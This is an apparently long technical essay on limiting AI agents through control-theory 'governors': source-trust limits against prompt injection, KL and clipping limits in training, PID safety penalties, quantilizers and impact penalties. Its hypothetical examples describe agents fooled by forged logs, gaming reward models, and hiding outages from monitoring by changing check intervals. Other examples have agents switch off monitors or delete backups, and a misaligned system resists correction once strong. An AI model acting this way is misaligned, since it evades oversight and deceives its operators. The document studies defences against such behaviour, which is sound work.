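| Source | What it may influence | What it may not influence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Goals and available tools | The governor's own settings |
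| Monitoring system | Which servers the agent inspects or restarts | Available tools |
| Support ticket | Which problem the agent investigates | Commands with lasting effects |
| Public web page | The agent's notes and answers | Any command that no other source supports |

The model can ignore a label in the prompt, so ordinary software has to enforce the limits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes a gateway that builds the list of permitted tools from the task's requirements, regardless of which tool names the model produces. Enforcing finer limits requires knowing which text led to which command. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) treats injection as a problem of tracking influence and describes records that link each action to the material it depended on. A cruder method is to withdraw permissions from the whole session once the agent has read an untrusted page. This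 is easy to enforce, but an agent that reads the web all day would soon have too few permissions to do its work.

Volume limits cap how much text one source can put into the agent's context, for instance 200 lines per log, with repeated entries counted once. They stop an attacker from swaying the agent through repetition or by crowding out other evidence, but they do little against a single well-placed sentence.

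The closest equivalent to clipping is a limit on how much one message may shift the agent's state, which software must be able to read as a number. Suppose a program outside the model records the probability that the servers are under attack, currently 1 percent, and the gateway permits an emergency shutdown only above 80 percent. A forged log entry then arrives that looks a thousand times more likely during an attack than otherwise. Ordinary updating would multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise the probability to 91 percent. If no source may multiply the odds by more than 10, the entry raises it to only 9 percent. A second independent source could raise it to 50 percent and a third to 91 percent, so a shutdown would need three sources. The cap has to apply to each source, not each message, because otherwise the forger could write three entries.

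### Gubernaut

*Gubernaut*, which Dushyant Sharma published in July 2026, applies a numerical state of this kind to an agent's temper. Sharma wanted to stop conversational agents from becoming heated or defensive under provocation. A small language model rates each incoming message for intensity I, from 0 to 1, and for valence v, from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly). Ordinary code computes the provocation as P = I × max(0, −v), so a heated but friendly message counts as zero. It then updates a quantity called arousal:

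arousal ← arousal + gP − d

Here g is the gain and d is a constant decay, and the code keeps the result within fixed limits. P cannot exceed 1, so one message can add at most g − d, however hostile it is. Arousal builds up under sustained hostility and decays when the hostility stops. When arousal is high, the controller instructs the main model to respond to the evidence and not to the emotional charge, and lowers the model's sampling temperature to make its output less random. After the attack, the controller instructs the model to start afresh. A separate trigger skips the gradual build-up if a single hostile message is intense enough. The controller also measures repetition and instructs the agent to try a different approach when the conversation is stuck.

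Sharma tested the controller on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, using 17 single messages and five scripted conversations of ten turns. Each model also judged all four models' replies on a five-point scale of reactivity. On the single messages, the governed agent was calmer in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. Sharma had decided in advance to require all 16, so the test narrowly failed. The average improvement was 1.48 points for Gemini, 0.61 for Opus, 0.47 for Grok and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, which was already calm. Arousal fell as intended when the scripted attacker apologised, dropping from 0.345 to 0.207 over three turns with Gemini.

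These results do not establish that the feedback loop kept the agent calm. The comparison agent had a plain prompt, and Sharma has not yet compared the controller with a fixed instruction to stay calm. An accident in an early trial suggests that such an instruction might have a considerable effect. A fault in the test software set the provocation to zero throughout, so the controller never restrained the agent, but the agent still passed. Sharma attributes this to the calm default instructions, the lower temperature and other fixed parts of the design.

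Sharma's first version measured intensity without valence, so it treated a heartfelt apology as a further attack, and arousal rose. Adding valence fixed that, but valence measures tone, not intent, so a hostile message in warm language can still count as friendly. Sharma has not tested whether an attacker could manipulate the model that produces the ratings or persuade the main model to ignore the controller's instructions.

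### No natural scale of surprise

The analogy with a Kalman filter is weakest at the gate. A filter computes the expected spread of its prediction errors from a model of the system and its sensors, so "1.96 standard deviations" has a definite meaning. There is no comparable unit for how far a sentence like "the backups are corrupt, delete them" departs from what an agent expects. A language model can calculate how improbable the wording is, but that is a poor guide to danger, because an injected instruction can be fluent and ordinary and a true report of a fire in the data centre would be very surprising.

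A text gate therefore needs a learned score, and the score can be wrong. *CausalArmor* (2026), which tries to trace an agent's proposed actions to the text that caused them, lists three recurring problems with filters for untrusted text. Attackers use phrasing that is new to the filter, the filter removes information that the task needs, and its accuracy varies with the subject and the format of the tools. Retraining the score only on messages it has accepted would add the bias that Or found in numerical gates. The gate is also weak at the start of a new task, because the agent has no established belief to compare with the first message. PX4 has the same problem at start-up, when it cannot automatically detect a satellite fault.

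Many developers cannot directly control the model's beliefs. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) observes that teams building on a model hosted by another company can control only what the model is permitted to do. They can still cap the numbers their own software keeps and require independent sources before allowing a drastic command, but a false message that gets through will affect everything the model writes next.

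## Limiting how fast and how far learning changes the agent

A false message usually affects one task, but learning can make its effect permanent. Suppose a forged log entry leads the web-server agent to switch off a firewall, and the developer later retrains the agent on records of that work. The next version may switch off firewalls readily. A governor on learning limits how far each training update, and all the updates together, can change the agent. Engineers already use many such limits, mostly to stop training from breaking down and only sometimes to keep the model safe.

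### A step that overshoots

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model performs. Gradient descent does this by calculating the slope of the loss at the current weights and moving the weights downhill by that slope times a learning rate.

A model with two weights might have a loss that forms a long, narrow valley. Across the valley, the slope is 10 times the distance from the valley floor. Along the valley, it is only 0.1 times the distance from the lowest point. At a learning rate of s, each step multiplies the distance across the valley by 1 − 10s, so the learning rate acts like the gain in the mill engine. A rate of 0.25 multiplies the distance by −1.5, so every step lands higher up on the opposite wall. Any rate above 0.2 fails in this way. A rate of 0.05 is safe, but the weights take about 138 steps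 to halve the remaining distance along the valley. The table compares the usual remedies.

| Rule | Across the valley | Along the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.25 | Overshoots further at each step | Distance halves in 27 steps |
| Learning rate 0.05 | Distance halves at each step | Distance halves in 138 steps |
| Learning rate 0.25, momentum 0.9 | Swings halve every 13 steps | Slow swings halve every 13 steps |
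| Levenberg-Marquardt, damping 1 | Distance falls 91 percent at each step | Distance halves in 7 steps |
| Learning rate 0.25, slope clipped at 1 | Bounces forever between points 0.25 apart | Slower than without clipping |

Momentum adds 90 percent of the previous step to each new one. Successive slopes across the valley point in opposite directions and largely cancel, while those along it point the same way and build up. The weights therefore make progress at a learning rate that would fail without momentum. At the end, the accumulated speed carries the weights somewhat past the lowest point before they return.

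Levenberg-Marquardt damping divides the slope by the curvature plus a damping constant. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, and it is 10 across this valley and 0.1 along it. Without the constant, the method would reach the bottom in one step if the curvatures were exact, but an estimated curvature close to zero produces an enormous step. For example, a slope of 1 divided by a curvature of 0.001 gives a step of 1,000, which a damping constant of 1 cuts to just under 1. Programs usually raise the constant after a step that increases the loss and lower it after one that reduces the loss, so the constant is itself under feedback control.

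Gradient clipping limits the size of each step. In the example, it caps the slope at 1, so no step is longer than 0.25. This stops the swings from growing but doesn't damp them, so they never die away. Clipping therefore protects well against an occasional huge slope but poorly against a learning rate that is too high.

### Limiting the change in behaviour

The size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect, because one small change may leave the model's behaviour as it was and another may transform it. Trust-region methods instead limit the change in the policy, the probabilities with which the agent chooses each action in each situation. They usually measure it by KL divergence:

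KL(old, new) = sum over actions of old probability × ln(old probability / new probability)

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. A divergence of up to 0.01 allows an agent that restarted a faulty server 50 percent of the time to restart it 57 percent of the time. It also allows the probability of an action to rise from 1 percent to 3.1 percent, which matters if that action is dangerous.

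Trust regions come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The developer has to estimate how well a new policy would do from data that the old policy gathered. The estimate gets worse as the policies move apart, because the new one would visit situations that the old one seldom reached. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on the damage:

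true performance of new policy ≥ estimated performance − C × largest KL divergence in any situation

If a training method always maximises the right-hand side, true performance cannot fall. The constant C is 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on future rewards and ε is the largest advantage, meaning how much better or worse one action is than the policy's average. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, C is about 39,600. An update with a divergence of 0.01 would then need an estimated gain of almost 400 for the proof to guarantee any improvement.

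Such a large penalty allows only tiny steps, so Schulman and colleagues replaced it with a constraint. Their algorithm, TRPO, maximises the estimated performance while keeping the KL divergence at or below a bound δ, which they set at 0.01 in all their experiments. They bounded the average divergence across situations because bounding the largest was impractical. With these changes, the proof no longer strictly covers the algorithm. Simulated robots still learned to swim, hop and walk with TRPO, but they never learned to hop or walk forwards with a similar method that used a fixed penalty.

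TRPO's successor is simpler. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the limit applies to the ratio r between an action's new and old probabilities. With A for the action's advantage, the PPO algorithm maximises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ε sets the width of the allowed range and is typically 0.2. At that value, training gains nothing by raising the probability of an action that turned out well above 1.2 times its old value, or by cutting the probability of one that turned out badly below 0.8 times its old value. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the formula still counts the whole mistake and training can correct it. A probability can still leave the range, because the clip only removes the incentive to go further and updates for other situations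 change the same weights.

An experiment on seven simulated robot tasks compared training with and without the limit. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, training with no limit averaged −0.39. A clip of 0.2 averaged 0.82, and clips of 0.1 and 0.3 averaged 0.76 and 0.70.

A clip behaves more like a switch than the graded limit it appears to be. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved in *KLip-PPO* that it has exactly the same effect on training as a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample. That penalty jumps at the edge of the allowed range.

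### The KL penalty as a governor

The 2017 PPO paper also tested a version that replaces the clip with a penalty, β × KL, and adjusts β automatically. After each update, the program measures the KL divergence between the old and new policies. For the next update, it doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. This is a feedback governor in which the divergence is the measured variable, the target is the set point, and β corresponds to the steam valve. The best adaptive version scored 0.74 on the robot tasks, only slightly above the 0.72 of the best fixed penalty. Its practical advantage is that the starting value of β hardly matters.

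The gain is high because, in the simplest approximation, doubling β halves the size of an update, which quarters the divergence. A reading of 1.6 times the target would then fall to 0.4 times the target, the program would halve β, and the readings would keep alternating between the two values. Real updates respond less sharply, because training stops before it has fully optimised the penalised objective. Schulman and colleagues found that readings far from the target were rare.

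Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a much gentler rule. They trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to write text that people preferred. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict people's choices and supplied the reward. A KL penalty kept the trained model close to the original, partly to keep its text coherent and partly because the reward model was reliable only on text like the text it had learned from. Runs with the same β but different random starts ended at quite different distances from the original, so in some experiments they let β adjust:

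error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

| Divergence, as a multiple of the target | PPO's rule multiplies β by | Ziegler's rule multiplies β by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.02 |

Under the second rule, the penalty can rise by at most 2 percent per update, so doubling it takes about 35 updates, compared with one under PPO's rule. Unlike PPO's rule, the second rule also corrects small errors.

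The two governors measure different things, which probably justifies their different gains. PPO's rule measures the divergence between one update and the next, which a new β changes at once. Ziegler and colleagues' rule measures the total distance from the original model, which builds up over many updates and takes many more to shrink. With a high gain, their rule would keep raising the penalty long after it was high enough. But the gentler rule responds slowly in an emergency. If the divergence suddenly reached five times its target, the penalty would be only 22 percent higher after ten updates.

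Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a proportional controller, but in Åström and Murray's terms it is closer to an integral one. Each correction multiplies the existing β, so β accumulates the effect of all past errors and stops changing only when the error is zero.

### Damping a penalty on harm

The same kind of governor can limit harm directly. A developer gives the agent a cost for each hazardous event, sets a limit on the average cost, and subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The traditional method, which goes back to Lagrange multipliers in calculus, raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below:

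new λ = max(0, λ + K × (cost − limit))

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised this as integral control, which tends to overshoot and oscillate. The agent learns to earn reward by taking risks, the cost passes the limit, and λ starts to climb. By the time λ is large enough to correct the behaviour, the agent has violated the limit many times. The cost then falls well below the limit while λ is still high, and the cycle starts again. They saw this oscillation in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried.

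Their remedy was a full PID controller, the standard industrial type, which adds proportional and derivative terms to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_P × (cost − limit) + K_I × sum of past errors + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The program keeps the integral term's sum at or above zero, so a long safe period can't offset later violations. The proportional term damped most of the oscillations. The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can act before the agent breaks the limit. It is zero when the cost falls, so it doesn't penalize improvement. Suppose the limit is 50 and the cost in successive rounds is 20, 32 and 44. The integral term adds nothing in these rounds, but a derivative term with a gain K_D of 0.1 adds 1.2 to the penalty weight λ in the second round. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, the derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's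 approach to the limit.

Raising the integral gain alone also stopped the oscillations, but λ then jumped between its extremes and the agent earned less reward. With a proportional term and a moderate integral gain, λ was steady enough for the agent to keep learning its task. Stooke and colleagues also divided each update by 1 + λ, since a large penalty would otherwise change the weights sharply.

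This method controls an average over many attempts, so it does not protect against an event that must never happen. It suits problems where a few violations during training are tolerable, such as wear on a robot's joints or minor service interruptions.

### Which limits training still uses

Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained language models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. This training has changed which limits they place on learning. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, loosened one limit and dropped another.

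PPO's clip limits how much a word's probability can change in one round of training. With ε at 0.2, a word with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, but a word at 90 percent has a ceiling of 108 percent, which is no limit. The clip therefore biases learning towards what the model already does, as well as slowing it. Under this clip, the model's answers to the same question became nearly identical. Researchers call this entropy collapse, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. DAPO raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 but left the lower one at 0.8, because loosening the lower one would have let training push rare words to zero. The change cuts the minimum number of rounds a 1 percent word needs to reach 50 percent from 22 to 16. Entropy recovered, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 36 to 38 percent.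 Other changes raised it to 50 percent. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses the same uneven clip so that a rare successful bug fix can have a large effect on the model.

DAPO also removed the KL penalty that tied the model to its starting point, on the grounds that a reasoning model must move far from it. *UloRL* (2025), another system for training reasoning, did the same. Both base rewards on a program's check of each answer, so there is no reward model to exploit. The penalty is still standard when the reward comes from people's preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that without it the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) offers a compromise that makes the penalty stronger where the original model was confident and weaker where it was unsure. This beat a uniform penalty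 on addition problems.

The limit on each update has remained in use more than the limit on total distance. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) both present new algorithms for language models and still start from TRPO's bound.

Removing the KL penalty may make another governor necessary, since the penalty also preserves entropy, according to an argument cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025). That review also reports that sampling words more randomly only delays entropy collapse. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that a fixed entropy bonus does little in language models, partly because it also rewards absurd words, and proposes an adaptive bonus restricted to reasonable ones. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a feedback governor that sets a target entropy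 of 0.2, adjusts the strength of the bonus in steps of 0.005, and applies the bonus only when entropy is at or below the target. With this governor, the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model generally stayed above 0.2 while its competition score kept improving.

Entropy matters for safety as well as for scores. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more a model's entropy collapsed, the less its confidence matched its accuracy. When an agent is confident but wrong, its confidence does not show that its next command needs checking.

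Other governors act inside the model during its initial training. A language model computes attention scores, which determine how much each earlier word influences the present one, in many parallel units called heads. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes how these scores can grow out of control. In a smaller trial run with Muon, an efficient training algorithm, the largest score soon passed 1,000, a level that often makes training unstable. Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks every head after every update. If a head's largest score S exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies each of the two sets of weights that produce the score by √(100/S). For a score of 400, it halves both sets, which brings the score back to 100.

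QK-Clip corrects the cause of the high reading. An older method capped the scores, but the underlying products could still grow behind the cap, rather like windup in a saturated controller. QK-Clip also does not change heads whose scores stay within the limit. According to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a Chinese commentary on the report, 12.7 percent of heads triggered it at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did afterwards. The model finished training on 15.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, without a sudden jump in the loss.

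Other developers have adopted QK-Clip with different settings. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model whose developers checked the scores every 10 steps and raised the limit from 100 to 200 for training on long texts. *DriveZero* (2026), on a driving system, reports that a limit of 1,000 was enough to remove the jumps in the loss. But *Musec* (2026) found that training with Muon and QK-Clip still oscillated in some runs and failed on two of three small models at the highest learning rate, so limiting the scores does not guarantee stable training. QK-Clip also does not affect what the model learns to do, and a model can learn harmful behaviour even when training is smooth.

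### Small steps add up

A limit on each update does not limit the total change. Total variation shows this most clearly. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of actions, and it runs from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with nothing in common. Pinsker's inequality, which *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies to TRPO, relates it to KL divergence:

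total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

An update with a KL divergence of 0.01 therefore has a total variation of at most 0.071. In the worst case, these changes add up, so the bound is 0.99 after 14 updates and 1.06 after 15. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing from the 15th update on, and training runs often have thousands of updates.

The drift can come close to this worst case. Suppose the server agent deletes old backups without asking 1 percent of the time. If every update raises that probability as far as a KL divergence limit of 0.01 allows, the probability passes 99 percent on the twentieth update. A reward that consistently favours deletion pushes every update in the same direction, whereas updates in random directions would partly cancel.

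The obvious remedy is a second limit on the distance from a fixed reference model, as in the work of Ziegler and colleagues. The limit has to be small to guarantee much. In one experiment, they set a target KL divergence of 8 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Pinsker's inequality then gives a total variation of at most 2, which guarantees nothing because total variation can never exceed 1. Such a limit may still help in practice, but only tests can show how much.

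The reference version must also stay fixed. If the server company retrains its agent every month and measures the distance only from the previous month's version, it limits the change in each month but not the total change. The company would do better to keep the first approved version and compare every later one with it on the same set of tasks. The comparison should include the agent's notes, since they can change its behaviour while the weights stay the same.

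### Gaming the reward without going far

An agent can stay close to a reference model and still game its reward, earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted. A small change in probabilities is sometimes enough. Suppose one response in a million is useless but scores 10,000 because of a flaw in the reward model. Training that raises the probability of this response to one in a thousand adds 10 to the average score. The KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.006, less than if the probability of one of two options rose from 50 to 57 percent.

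*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved the general result. The paper treats the score as the sum of true usefulness and error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policies can reach any score you like with a divergence close to zero, yet are no more useful than the original model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, relaxing the penalty can make the model as useful as you like. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice.

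They also tested two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed on the whole. A search for high-scoring nonsense found text so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would have added more than 13 nats of divergence and raised the score by only about 0.02. The two models show little sign of this kind of gaming, but it remains a possibility to test for in each new reward model.

Kwa and colleagues suspect, based on a simple model but no proof, that a governor that holds the divergence at a fixed target could make matters worse. Training can still raise the score by making rare exploits more extreme, and letting ordinary quality fall can leave more of the fixed divergence for those exploits. A bounded reward prevents this heavy-tailed failure, and DAPO's reward is bounded, at 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. However, a bounded reward can still be wrong, such as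 when the checking program accepts a bad answer.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) identifies a different weakness in the usual penalty, which compares the probabilities of actions even though one action can lead to a completely different situation. An agent that switches off its monitoring system and otherwise acts as before has changed one action in a long task, but it spends the rest of the task in a situation that the original agent almost never reached. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often each agent is in each situation and takes each action there.

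They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, the sum of new² / old over all outcomes, minus 1. Squaring gives much more weight to rare outcomes that have become common. In the example of the useless response, chi-squared divergence is about 1, roughly 50 times its value for the move from 50 to 57 percent, whereas KL divergence is larger for the move from 50 to 57 percent.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these measures on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model. In all four, limiting occupancy measures gave better results on the true goal than limiting action probabilities. With action probabilities, they had difficulty in some cases finding a penalty that prevented gaming and still allowed improvement. The weak point of limiting occupancy is that a complicated agent's occupancy is too large to count, so they trained a second network to estimate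 the difference. The method also assumes that the reward tracks the true goal under the original policy, and it needs a stronger penalty where the reward tracks that goal only weakly.

### Feedback between rounds of self-improvement

All these problems become more serious when an AI system helps build its successor, which then builds the next. Beren Millidge argues in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* that no starting point could be good enough to stay good through many such rounds. He compares the problem to sending a rocket to Mars, which nobody could aim so exactly at launch that it needed no further steering. Engineers instead have the rocket measure and correct its course on the way. Similarly, the first AI system's values would only need to be good enough for later corrections to work.

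If each round of learning moves a measure of misbehaviour by 3 points, the deviation reaches 30 after ten rounds without correction. If the developer removes half of the measured deviation after each round, it never exceeds 6 before a correction or 3 after one. The developer can do this without knowing why the drift occurs. But a drift in something that nobody measures still reaches 30.

Millidge lists what such a loop requires:

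- Sensors must detect misalignment of many kinds. He suggests behavioural tests, simulated attacks and interpretability.
- Actuators, such as further training or direct edits to the model, must move it back. Their exact effect can be uncertain, but they must at least push in the right direction.
- Developers must define the set point and the distance from it precisely enough to compute them.
- The delay must be short compared with a round of improvement, since a long delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable. Developers have an advantage over rocket engineers here, because they can pause the AI between rounds while they test it.

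Commenters on the post doubted the sensors and the set point most. One pointed out that nobody can reliably measure how far a model is from being aligned, and argued that anyone who could would be able to train the model directly on that measure and would not need control theory. The lack of a reliable measure is a strong objection, but having one would not necessarily make control theory unnecessary. A test that is too slow or expensive to run at every training step can still guide corrections between rounds. Keeping the test out of training also keeps it useful as a test, since a model trained on a measure may learn to satisfy only that measure.

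Another commenter thought that Millidge had misread the pessimists. In the commenter's view, their main fear is that the first system already has the wrong goals and accepts correction only while it is too weak to resist. Feedback would then appear to work for several rounds and fail once the system was strong enough to resist. Adjusting the gain would not solve this problem, because the sensors would read normal until then.

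In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Gordon Worley argues that a system that observes and acts on the results of its own actions is dangerous because it can improve without human help. A system without this feedback depends on a person to improve it, and that person can refuse. Worley proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially those that improve themselves or train other AIs, and guesses that it would make humanity perhaps 20 percent safer.

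Worley admits that the line between open-loop and closed-loop systems is hard to draw. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together, and a language model with fixed weights can form one through its memory. A commenter added that factories have run closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, with limits on how fast and how far the controllers may change anything. This is a good argument against banning all feedback, but factory controllers do not design their successors, as an AI agent might.

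Worley and Millidge could both accept a rule that an AI stops improving after each round until people have tested the result. Worley is worried about a loop in which an AI pursues its own goal more effectively each time. Millidge wants a loop in which somebody else measures and corrects the AI, and he expects people to take part directly if each round lasts weeks or months. If the rounds became too fast for people, Millidge would allow automated tests to take over, but Worley would forbid it.

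Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, included something like this pause in the legislation he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. In control terms, this is a rate limit, which would allow about four to six rounds a year. It does not limit how much a model may change in one round, and it helps only if testers can find a serious fault in that time and have the authority to extend the wait.

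## Limiting how hard and how far ahead the agent plans

Searching longer for a plan can make an agent more dangerous, even if its weights don't change. Suppose the server company scores each plan by the uptime that its monitoring system is likely to report. One plan in 10,000 makes the monitoring system check the servers less often and then restarts faulty servers between checks, so the outages never appear in the figures. This plan scores higher than any plan that doesn't hide outages. An agent that compares 10 plans and picks the highest-scoring one has a 0.1 percent chance of finding such a plan. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 10 percent, and with 50,000 it is over 99 percent.

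Reviewing each command separately would probably miss this plan, because changing a check interval and restarting a server are both routine. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

People may not recognise a plan that exploits a flaw in the score, even when they see all of it. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, so a baffling move that helped it win was a good one. When the score is only a proxy for what the designers want, a baffling plan with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the score, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people will always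 be able to tell which.

A budget for computing power shortens the search. The limits in this section instead change which plan the search selects.

### Sampling from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each plan in a collection, such as the plans human operators would be likely to choose. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

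This puts a ceiling on harm that the score leaves out. Let D(a) be the base probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The top fraction has a total base probability of q, so choosing only from that fraction multiplies the probability of each plan in it by at most 1/q. Every other plan drops to zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the hidden cost of plan a, and is never negative, then

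expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (1/q) × expected cost of the base

Suppose the base is 10,000 equally likely plans from the company's records. Ten of them cause an outage that costs 50,000 dollars, and the rest do no harm. A plan picked at random costs 50 dollars on average. With q at 0.1, the agent picks at random from the 1,000 best-scoring plans. In the worst case, all ten harmful plans are among them, so the chance of an outage is 1 percent and the average cost is 500 dollars, ten times the base's. An agent that always took the top plan might cause an outage every time, and a quantilizer with q at 0.001 might too, because all ten plans in its top fraction could be harmful.

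According to MIRI, quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way. A developer can get the same limit without listing any plans by drawing n plans from a language model and running the one with the best score. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The expected cost of running the best of 10 plans is therefore at most ten times that of running a single randomly drawn plan.

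The ceiling applies to every plan separately, whereas a KL penalty limits only an average. In the earlier example of a flawed reward model, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 could raise the probability of the useless response from one in a million to at most one in 100,000, instead of one in a thousand.

The guarantee depends on the base. Suppose operators silence an alert in 5 percent of incidents, and silencing alerts improves the score. Plans that silence an alert would fill half of the top tenth, so the quantilizer would silence an alert half the time. This example violates an assumption explained in *When to use quantilization*, that teachers may leave some failures out of the score but not the mistakes they often make themselves. A base that is too cautious causes a different failure, because the quantilizer cannot choose a plan that the base lacks.

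Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If a harmful plan takes three steps, and operators would independently choose each step 1 percent of the time, they would complete the plan once in a million tasks. An agent that picks from the top tenth at every step could take each step 10 percent of the time and complete the plan once in a thousand tasks, which is 1,000 times as often as the operators instead of 10 times. Choosing the whole plan at once restores the factor of 10, but the agent can then respond only to events that the plan anticipates. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions over many steps and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally harder to run than ordinary optimisation, at least when the number of possible states is finite.

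Carey added that the ceiling is useful if the score overestimates how good plans are, because the hidden part is then mostly harm. If the hidden part can also add value without limit, large benefits elsewhere in the base could offset large harms in the top tenth, and the base's average would look harmless. In that case, only imitating the base has a guarantee.

Carey's experiments with quantilizers had mixed results. They used recordings of people playing three simulated games, each with a misleading score. For example, a one-legged hopper earned points for leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers outperformed the maximising agent in all three games, but only the quantilizer with q at 0.01 in the hopper game clearly outperformed plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball,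 the only game where the theory guarantees a benefit.

### Penalising side effects

An impact penalty does not need a collection of good plans. The designer supplies a baseline, a version of the world with less interference from the agent, and the agent loses reward for departing from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total as

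reward for the task − β × deviation from the baseline

A suitable weight β deters the agent from careless damage but still allows necessary damage. An agent crossing a room should go around a vase, because breaking it saves only a moment, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty for damage exceeds the small gain from the shortcut but not the large reward for the omelette.

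Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by relative reachability. For every state, they compare how easily the agent could reach it from the baseline and from the present state. The reachability of a state N steps away is γ to the power N, where γ is 1 or slightly less. If γ is 0.9 and a state is two steps from the baseline but five from the present state, its reachability has fallen from 0.81 to 0.59. The penalty is the average decrease in reachability over all states, with increases counted as zero. An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was the same as for breaking one.

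Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Let Qᵢ(a) be how well the agent could still achieve goal i after action a. The reward becomes

task reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(do nothing)

Suppose the server agent has to free some disk space, and its auxiliary goals are to restore a backup, deploy a new version and search the logs. If it does nothing, each goal is worth 10. Deleting the backups earns a task reward of 1 but reduces the first goal's value to 0, so the fraction is 10/30. Compressing the logs earns 0.9 and reduces the third goal's value to 9, so the fraction is 1/30. At a λ of 0.67, the default in the experiments, deletion scores 0.78 and compression 0.88, so the agent compresses the logs. If λ were below a third, it would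 delete the backups.

The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in a small grid world. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) showed that a single random goal was enough in a more complex game. This seems to work because breaking things interferes with almost any goal.

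If the penalty is too large, the best plan is to do nothing. In the grid worlds, the task ends when the agent reaches its destination, after which it can pursue no other goal. Every Qᵢ is then 0 and the fraction is 1, so finishing a task worth 1 earns 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

A poor baseline causes more subtle failures, which both teams demonstrated:

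| Baseline | Comparison | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent takes a diner's sushi off a conveyor belt so that nobody eats it |
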